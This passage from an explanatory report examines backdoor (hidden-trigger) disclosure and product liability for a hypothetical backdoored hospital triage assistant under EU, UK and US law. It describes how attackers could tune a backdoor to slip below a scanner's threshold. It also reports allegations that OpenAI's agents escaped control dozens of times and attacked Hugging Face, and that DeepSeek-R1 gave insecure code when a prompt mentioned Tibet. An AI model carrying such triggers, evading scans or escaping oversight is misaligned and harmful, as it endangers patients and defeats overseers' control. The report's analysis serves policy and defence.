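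| Unresolved anomalies | How many there are, how serious they could be and who is investigating | The inputs and outputs involved |
| End | A date, and the changes that end the statement earlier | Nothing |

The requirement in the first row prevents selective reporting. A developer that can choose which scans to report can publish a clean result by leaving out those that raised a flag. Even an honest developer with a clean model will often have flags to report. If it runs ten independent scans, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Buyers should therefore not treat one unexplained flag as proof of a hidden trigger. A developer that reports ten scans and one flag may well have been more careful than one that reports a single clean scan.

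The list of untested conditions is the most useful entry for a hospital, because the hospital can compare it with its own patients. If the tests included no Polish records and a tenth of the hospital's patients arrive with letters written in Polish, the hospital can ask for that test before it buys. The list can't be complete, since nobody can list conditions they never thought of, but it should at least cover the languages, dates, record formats and kinds of trigger that the tests left out.

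The end date matters because these statements age quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap he thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Six months would be a reasonable maximum for a fixed file like the triage assistant's. The weights would not have changed by then, but someone might have published a better scanner or a way to evade the old one. For a model behind an online service, the statement should expire whenever the developer changes the model.

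### What to publish and what to withhold

Some of this information would help attackers. Someone who knows a scanner's threshold can adjust a backdoor until it scores just below it, and someone who knows that a scan catches 95% of trigger phrases but only 10% of other triggers will avoid phrases. But a capable attacker could probably guess that weakness from published research, whereas a hospital that sees only an average detection rate of 70% could badly misjudge its risk. Developers should therefore publish broad detection rates for each type of trigger, but not the thresholds.

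Publication also helps an attacker less once the backdoored file has been released. The attacker cannot use the statement to redesign that backdoor, although they might learn that the scan missed it. Publication mainly helps people planning the next attack, so a laboratory can publish more about a method once it has replaced that method. A working trigger phrase, however, should stay confidential until hospitals have withdrawn or replaced the affected model.

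Secrecy protects open-weight models less, since an attacker can download one and run the same public scanners. Disclosure is also more useful for these models, because independent researchers can test the gaps that the developer lists. CrowdStrike found the conditional behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 without the developer's help.

California's SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A disclosure rule could add that trade secrecy never justifies hiding a detection rate, the number of anomalies or the access inspectors had, since none of these would help a competitor much.

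A confidential annex is useful only if someone with authority reads all of it. In Illinois, even the state officials who ask for an audit report will get a redacted copy. For the triage assistant, the notified body should read the whole annex and confirm publicly that the annex supports the summary.

### What redaction cost METR's readers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside evaluator can learn much that it cannot publish. The assessment covered how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not hidden triggers. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and kept the right to redact it. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might speed up its competitors.

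That may be a good reason, because publishing details of a faster research method could help every developer move faster and so increase the risks that METR was assessing. But readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it. An outside expert might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

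Outside reviewers need to see the evidence behind a company's conclusion to judge whether the conclusion is justified. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on an employee survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on the list of survey questions and an internal review, neither of which was public.

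A public summary can also express more certainty than the private document behind it. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. This small difference mattered because Anthropic used the factor of two as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A private annex should add detail to the public statement, and any serious doubt in the annex should also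 appear in the public statement.

If a developer reports that "an independent laboratory scanned the model and found nothing" but omits the backdoor scan's detection rate, readers cannot tell whether the result makes a trigger much less likely or barely changes the odds.

METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every inspector's contract should include the same right. Heavy redaction can also be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

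### Whether candour invites lawsuits

A published list of anomalies and untested conditions could help an injured patient sue the triage maker, so a company lawyer might advise publishing as little as possible. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) accepts that candour in a prospectus can help people who later sue, but suggests that understatement may expose the company to more legal risk.

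American case law supports this for investors. In 2018, Google found that a software fault had exposed private data on its social network, but its parent company, Alphabet, told shareholders that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, because a warning that something *could* happen may mislead when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have taken this into account. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

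*Omnicare* supports the same conclusion, since a company that explains how it formed an opinion gives others less basis for alleging a misleading omission. Similarly, if the triage maker publishes that its scan missed 18 of 60 planted triggers, a hospital would struggle to claim later that the maker had promised a clean model.

Disclosing a serious anomaly does not protect a company that then ignores it, because the disclosure proves that the company knew. This gives the company a reason to investigate the anomaly. The lawyer's advice makes more sense where disclosure is voluntary and competitors stay silent. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* disagreed about whether the ban on misleading statements would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. One replied that penalties for bad-faith falsehoods do more good than harm as long as the law also requires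 companies to say something detailed.

The disclosure statement should be mandatory, so that a company does not look worse than its competitors for being frank. The law could also protect a developer from claims that its statement was misleading, provided that the developer reported every method and result accurately and had a reasonable basis for its conclusions. This protection should cover only the statement's wording, so a patient injured by the assistant should still be able to claim for the injury.

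## Who pays when an undiscoverable defect causes harm

Suppose a hospital's triage assistant rates a woman having a heart attack as non-urgent because her referral letter contains the trigger phrase. She waits four hours and suffers lasting heart damage. The trigger is a *latent defect*, one that was present when the maker sold the product but that reasonable inspection did not reveal. Under ordinary negligence law, she would have to show that somebody was careless, and perhaps nobody was. Product liability law lets her claim from the producer of a defective product without proving carelessness. Her success may depend on whether she lives in the EU, the UK or the United States.

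### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it would cover an assistant that goes on sale in 2028. The older directive still applies to earlier products.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other states had draft laws. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A patient in a late state cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, because directives bind states. National courts must still interpret existing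 law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to sue the state for losses caused by its delay.

Great Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old directive. Northern Ireland is due to implement the new directive but had made no significant progress by June, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many state courts draw on the American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarise the law.

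### Whether the model is a product

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, and its preamble says this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet. Information, however, is not a product. In 2021, for example, the EU Court rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed printed advice that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. The triage maker would have a weak argument if it claimed that a rating is only information, because the preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

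It is less certain whether the directive covers the free base model. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting such software on a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. But a company can act commercially without charging, for instance if it gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services. A model may also fall outside the preamble's description of open-source software if the developer publishes the weights but not the code that produced them. Either way, the triage maker is responsible for a base model it builds into its own product.

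The British Act covers "goods" and does not mention software. It covers a medical device that contains software, but it may not cover a downloaded program. Coverage is most doubtful for an assistant that the hospital uses over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

In the leading American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the product liability claim, arguing that software is not a tangible good. The court refused in May 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product as long as the defect came from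 its design, rather than from ideas or expressions in its conversations.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes it as part of a trend in which courts look at how software is designed and what it does. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question is still open because the parties settled before the court reached the merits. A case citation in the National Law Review shows that the trial court had also declined to let the defendants appeal early, so no higher court ruled on the case.

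AI companies still dispute that product liability law covers chatbots. In a group of California cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). The triage assistant should be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot because its ratings express no ideas. It is more like an aeronautical chart. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide strictly liable, but distinguished the book from such charts, which it likened to a compass.

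### Whether the assistant is defective

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements, among other things. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it.

The triage assistant would probably fail this test, because people do not expect a harmless stock phrase to put heart attack patients at the back of the queue every time. An ordinary error would not necessarily show a defect, since people know that triage sometimes goes wrong. The maker could not avoid a finding of defect by pointing to a certificate that warns of possible hidden triggers, because under the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

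The EU Court made such claims easier in *Boston Scientific* (2015). German health insurers sued over pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from groups with an unusually high risk of failure, though nobody had shown that the particular devices were faulty. The Court held that a device could be defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, since patients with such implants are especially vulnerable. The new directive's preamble similarly lets a court find a product defective if it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective.

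A patient hardly needs this ruling for copies of one assistant. If someone proves that one hospital's copy has a trigger, a matching hash shows that another hospital's copy has it too. The ruling might matter more for another maker's assistant built on the same base model. That assistant has only a potential defect, because its maker's fine-tuning may have removed the trigger. But it would be hard to call the two assistants one production series, since each maker trained its own.

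Calling every open-weight model defective because 1% of them might have a trigger would be harder to justify than calling the suspect implants defective. The implants had a risk well above that of similar devices, whereas 1% would be the normal risk for open-weight models.

British courts also ask what safety people are entitled to expect. Since *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, English judges have been more willing to weigh a product's benefits and whether the producer could have avoided the risk. A producer could therefore argue that an assistant is safe enough if it saves more patients than it harms.

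Under American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some states use other tests for design defects, including whether the product met consumers' expectations.

| How the trigger got in | Likely defect | Main difficulty for the patient |
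|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the model file after its official release | Manufacturing | Showing that the file differs from the release |
| Someone poisoned the training data | Probably manufacturing, but disputed | Showing what design the developer intended |
| The model learned an accidental shortcut | Design | Showing a reasonable alternative |

The dispute about poisoned data arises because every copy of the model has the trigger, whereas a typical manufacturing defect affects only a few units. "Intended design" is also hard to define for a model. Defining it as "rates every patient correctly" is too broad, because every ordinary error would then count as a manufacturing defect.

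It seems better to compare the model with the recipe the developer meant to follow. A bakery that unknowingly uses poisoned flour has departed from its recipe, even if every loaf is poisoned. Likewise, a developer that collects web text intends to collect ordinary text, not documents planted to create a backdoor. If the defect is an accidental shortcut, the patient could propose an alternative, such as training on more varied records or hiding the clinic's stock phrases from the model.

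### Who must prove it

In all three legal systems, the patient must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Her own case is poor evidence of a trigger. In the earlier example, the assistant underrated 2% of the patients who needed immediate care when it had no trigger and 6.9% when it had one. If the chance of a trigger was 1% to begin with, one underrated patient raises it to only 3.4%.

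The hospital's monitoring data could help her much more. Suppose nurses reported 15 dangerous errors in one quarter. In the earlier example, the expected number of reports was about 4.5 without the trigger and 15.5 with it. If those are the only two possibilities, 15 reports raise the chance of a trigger from 1% to about 95%.

The patient's record may be even more useful, because an expert who has its exact text and the model file can delete one sentence at a time and run the assistant again. If deleting a harmless sentence changes the rating to urgent, the expert can insert that sentence into other records and see whether their ratings fall. A record with 40 sentences needs only 40 runs at first. A trigger that nobody found before sale can therefore be quite easy to find after an injury, although one that combines several facts would be harder to isolate.

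Suppose she can prove the trigger exists, but the hospital has lost the text of her record. Of every 69 underrated patients, the assistant would have rated about 49 correctly without the trigger. The chance that the trigger caused her rating is therefore about 71%, which is enough for a court that requires proof that something is more likely than not. If the phrase appeared in only 1% of records instead of 5%, the chance would be about 33% and she would probably lose.

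Article 9 of the EU directive helps the claimant get such evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, this includes documents that the maker has to compile for the purpose. The law firm Covington reports on its blog Inside Privacy that Denmark's draft law lets courts order such new documents, while Finland's limits orders to how existing evidence is presented.

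Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product is defective if any of these is true:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. One low rating would rarely be so obvious. The patient has a better chance if she argues that the maker broke a safety rule. Once the AI Act's duty on poisoning applies, she could show that the maker took no measures against tampered models. A missing log could also be enough if the law required the assistant to keep one.

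The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and that she faces excessive difficulties in proving it. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut this presumption, like the others. Faegre Drinker reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which may make the presumption easier to obtain. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, which the EU apparently did not intend. Even so, a 3.4% chance of a defect is hardly "likely", so disclosure of the monitoring data would probably help her more than this presumption.

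Britain has no equivalent presumptions, but judges can infer a defect. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), the Court of Appeal upheld a judgment for a cyclist whose handlebar had broken, although he had not shown exactly what was wrong with it.

American courts generally give claimants broad access to a company's documents before trial. Many also accept the *malfunction doctrine*, which lets a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from one, if other causes do not fully explain it. The doctrine suits a triage assistant less well than a new car whose brakes fail, because triage assistants also give wrong ratings without any hidden trigger. Several errors among patients of the same clinic would make the inference stronger.

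### Whether undiscoverability is an excuse

The *development-risk defence* lets a producer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. A 1976 proposal for the first product liability directive made producers liable for undiscoverable defects, but in 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt them. The 1985 compromise allowed the defence but let each country remove it.

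Article 11 of the new directive keeps the defence, but the standard is demanding. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU Court held that a producer must prove that even the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. The triage maker could not establish the defence by showing that its staff had never heard of a scanner that would have worked, or that its competitors did not use one.

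Two older cases suggest that the defence does not cover a known type of risk, even if nobody can detect it in the individual item. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court held the blood authorities liable to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, and the authorities were liable even though for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in 1995, after a reusable mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The industry knew that such bottles could have dangerous fine cracks, so it did not matter whether anyone could have found the crack in that bottle.

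Hidden triggers are now a known type of risk as well, because *Sleeper Agents* and later experiments described them publicly. The maker's own risk file should list a tampered base model as a hazard, and a patient's lawyer could use that file to show that the maker knew about the risk when it sold the assistant.

The best counterargument is that this describes the risk too broadly. Every drug company knows that a new medicine may have an unknown side effect, yet cases like thalidomide led to the defence. If general awareness that something might be wrong ruled out the defence, no producer could ever use it. The German ruling also concerned a fault in an individual bottle and left room for the defence for design faults. A trigger in every copy of the assistant looks more like a design fault than a fault in a single bottle.

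This is a serious argument, but a planted trigger still seems closer to infected blood than to an unknown side effect. The maker knows how the trigger could have got in and what harm it could do. It can act on that knowledge without finding the phrase, for example by requiring a nurse to assess patients without seeing the rating. If the trigger was an ordinary phrase, the testers also missed it because they did not think of it, not because of a gap in scientific knowledge. Anyone who had put the phrase into a few records could have seen the ratings fall.

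The maker's case is stronger if the trigger arose by accident and was of a kind nobody had described. It is also stronger for a cryptographic backdoor, which testers who see only outputs cannot feasibly detect. Izquierdo Grau finds it hard to imagine a vulnerability that nobody could have detected or foreseen, but such a backdoor could at least have been undetectable. A strict court might answer that the type of risk was known, because Goldwasser and colleagues had published the idea in 2022.

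Izquierdo Grau would limit the defence that a defect was undiscoverable mainly to medicines and food. On this view, AI is known to be unpredictable, so its unpredictability cannot count as an unknown risk. That is a good argument against a maker that blames its model's general unpredictability, but it does not settle whether a specific trigger was discoverable.

Software updates weaken the defence further. Under the directive, a product stays within the maker's control for as long as the maker can supply updates, and the preamble applies the discoverability test to that whole period. Suppose a laboratory publishes a scanner in 2030 that would find the trigger in an assistant sold in 2028. Even if a court accepted the defence against a claim by a patient injured in 2029, it should probably reject it against a claim by one injured in 2031.

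The directive's explicit exception for software, in Article 11(2), removes only the defence that the defect arose after sale. If poisoned records get into the assistant through the maker's own update, the maker cannot escape liability by showing that the original version was clean. It can still use the development-risk defence. Izquierdo Grau, writing about a draft, concluded that a maker cannot use that defence while it controls the product, but the final text does not go that far.

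EU countries will also differ on whether the defence exists, so a patient's claim that fails in Sweden could succeed in Finland. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Inside Privacy lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as also keeping it, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors.

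British law words the defence more generously. The test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered the defect. The EU Court accepted this wording in 1997 because there was no evidence that British judges applied it more leniently than the directive allowed. Since Brexit, British courts have had more freedom to interpret the wording.

In the United States, who pays depends largely on the type of defect. A company is liable for harm from a manufacturing defect even if nobody could have discovered the defect. But being undiscoverable usually helps the company defend against claims about design or missing warnings, because those claims depend on foreseeable risks. Legislatures can also change who pays. In 1970, the Illinois Supreme Court held a hospital strictly liable for hepatitis in blood, even though no test could have found it, but nearly every state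 now exempts blood from strict liability by statute. AI companies might seek a similar exemption if courts made them pay for harm from triggers that nobody could find.

An American patient's claim may also fail because of how the device was approved. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval, which the highest-risk medical devices need, blocks most claims under state law. Devices cleared because they resemble an existing product generally lack this protection.

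### Foreseeability in California's suit against OpenAI

A company that knows its models misbehave unpredictably may find it hard to call a particular incident unforeseeable. California makes this argument in the lawsuit it filed on 16 November 2026 over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

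The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply may help OpenAI argue that the suit is unfair, but it could make it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since the whole industry had identified the problem.

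California is suing under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not under product liability law, and no court has ruled on these allegations. The state wants the court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently.

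If the triage maker had seen no warning signs, it would be in a better position than OpenAI allegedly was. If nurses had reported a cluster of errors and the maker had ignored them, the cases would look much more alike.

### Who shares the bill

| Party | Position under EU law | How it might avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Triage maker | Liable as the manufacturer | Prove the development-risk defence, where it exists |
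| Base model's developer | Liable for a defective component | Show that it supplied the model outside a commercial activity |
| A company that later fine-tunes the assistant and resells it | Liable as a manufacturer if it changed the product substantially | Prove that the defect is in a part it did not affect |
| Hospital | Liable for carelessness under national law | Show that it followed the instructions and acted on warnings |
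| Attacker | Liable under national law | Stay unidentified |

The patient can claim the full amount from any company liable under the directive, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from an importer or authorised representative. These rules protect the patient if one company goes bankrupt, but they can leave the triage maker to pay the full amount if the developer gave the model away non-commercially and nobody can find the attacker.

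Under Article 13, the maker must pay in full even if a third party's act, such as the attacker's, contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The same applies if a nurse carelessly accepted the wrong rating, though the maker could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

A company that fine-tunes a model would find it hard to use the exception for unaffected parts. Someone who replaces a car's tyres can show that the brakes are unchanged, but fine-tuning may alter parameters throughout the model. The company would need to test the version it received and show that the trigger already worked in that version.

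A hospital that fine-tunes the assistant for its own patients may also count as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A certifier may owe damages under national law if it negligently skipped a useful check.

Contracts can change who ultimately pays, but they cannot reduce the patient's rights. The directive lets a small software company and the maker of the finished product agree that the maker will not reclaim damages from the software company. Germany and Slovakia leave this rule out of their draft laws, according to Inside Privacy, and Germany considers it unnecessary because its contract law already allows such agreements.

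British law also lets the patient claim in full from any liable producer, and a hospital is liable if it was negligent. In the United States, the developer of a base model can face a claim as the maker of a component. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses a mother's lawsuit that included such a claim against Google. The Florida court let that claim proceed. Many American states divide damages by each party's share of fault, so a patient there may recover less if a jury blames an attacker who cannot pay.

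### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It compensates only individuals, so the hospital cannot use it to recover the cost of replacing the assistant or hiring more nurses. The preamble also excludes purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination when they occur on their own. If a trigger moved a patient down the queue because of her ethnicity but the delay did not injure her, she would have no claim under the directive, though other laws might still help her.

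The directive excludes most of the likely victims of conditional misbehaviour like that of DeepSeek-R1. A company that received insecure code because its prompt mentioned Tibet could not claim under the directive for lost business or damaged professional data.

Time limits exclude some injuries as well. A patient has three years to sue after she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. Her right also normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. This limit extends to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, but not if only the defect is. If a trigger first became active eleven years after the sale, the patients it injured could not claim under the directive, unless a substantial modification had restarted the period.

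### Four possible reforms

The most direct reform would remove the development-risk defence. Article 18 already lets EU countries do this for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. A country could remove the defence for AI systems that decide who gets urgent medical care, for example. Patients would not have to pay for a risk they could neither see nor refuse, and makers would have a stronger reason to choose documented base models and require independent checks.

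Jones Day reports that Sweden and Germany want to keep the defence because it makes insurance prices predictable and preserves the incentive to innovate. Their concern is reasonable because liability cannot make a maker find an undetectable trigger, but it can still make the maker limit the harm. In the earlier calculation, the nurse's independent assessment prevented 90% of the injuries, whether or not anyone found the trigger.

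*Compulsory insurance* would make it more likely that there is money to pay a patient who wins. Suppose each serious injury costs €500,000 and 100 hospitals use the same assistant without a nurse check. A trigger present in 5% of records at every hospital would injure about 490 additional patients a year, costing €245 million. If the chance of such a trigger is 1%, the expected cost is €2.45 million a year, or €24,500 per hospital. With the nurse check, the expected cost per hospital falls to €2,450 a year.

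The average premium therefore looks affordable, but the insurer could face all the claims in the same year because every hospital runs the same file. It would need large reserves, a cap on what it pays or a public fund behind it. Insurers are already raising prices and tightening conditions because of the directive, according to Jones Day. Requiring insurance before anyone can estimate how often triggers occur might drive small makers out of the market.

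EU law already requires makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company. In the breast implant scandal, PIP's insurance was limited to France, and the EU Court ruled in 2020 that a German patient could not rely on the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality to challenge that limit. A compulsory policy for AI should therefore cover every country where the maker sells the product.

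A cheaper option would be for the law to presume both a defect and a causal link when a maker cannot produce the exact text its model received, the model file and its record of changes to the model. The directive already penalises a maker that withholds evidence, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence the maker has, so it does not cover text the maker never saved.

Honest makers could easily meet this requirement, and the records would let an expert test the patient's case. The presumption should cover only records that the maker had a clear duty to keep, since the triage system's maker cannot supply the base model's training data. Keeping good records also should not make a maker immune from liability.

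*Safe harbours* reduce the legal risk for companies that report problems. They could encourage a maker to warn hospitals as soon as it suspects a trigger, rather than waiting for a lawyer to approve the wording. Like the protection suggested earlier for accurate disclosure statements, a safe harbour should leave the patient's claim intact. It could reduce regulatory fines, or prevent courts from treating a prompt warning as an admission.

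The EU and the United States both have partial versions of this idea. The directive's preamble says a recall should not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective, though courts may consider the recall. American federal courts generally do not let claimants use later repairs as proof of a defect.

These reforms work best together. Removing the defence gives the patient a right to compensation, insurance makes it more likely that she is paid, and better records help her prove her claim. A narrow safe harbour could protect other patients by prompting earlier warnings. If a government can adopt only one reform quickly, the presumption about records is the best choice, because it needs no estimate of how common triggers are and costs careful makers little.

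Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are pushing for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses a model. Criminal liability may suit a company that ignores clear warnings or an attacker who plants a trigger. It makes little sense for a maker that searched carefully for triggers, disclosed what it could not rule out and still missed one.
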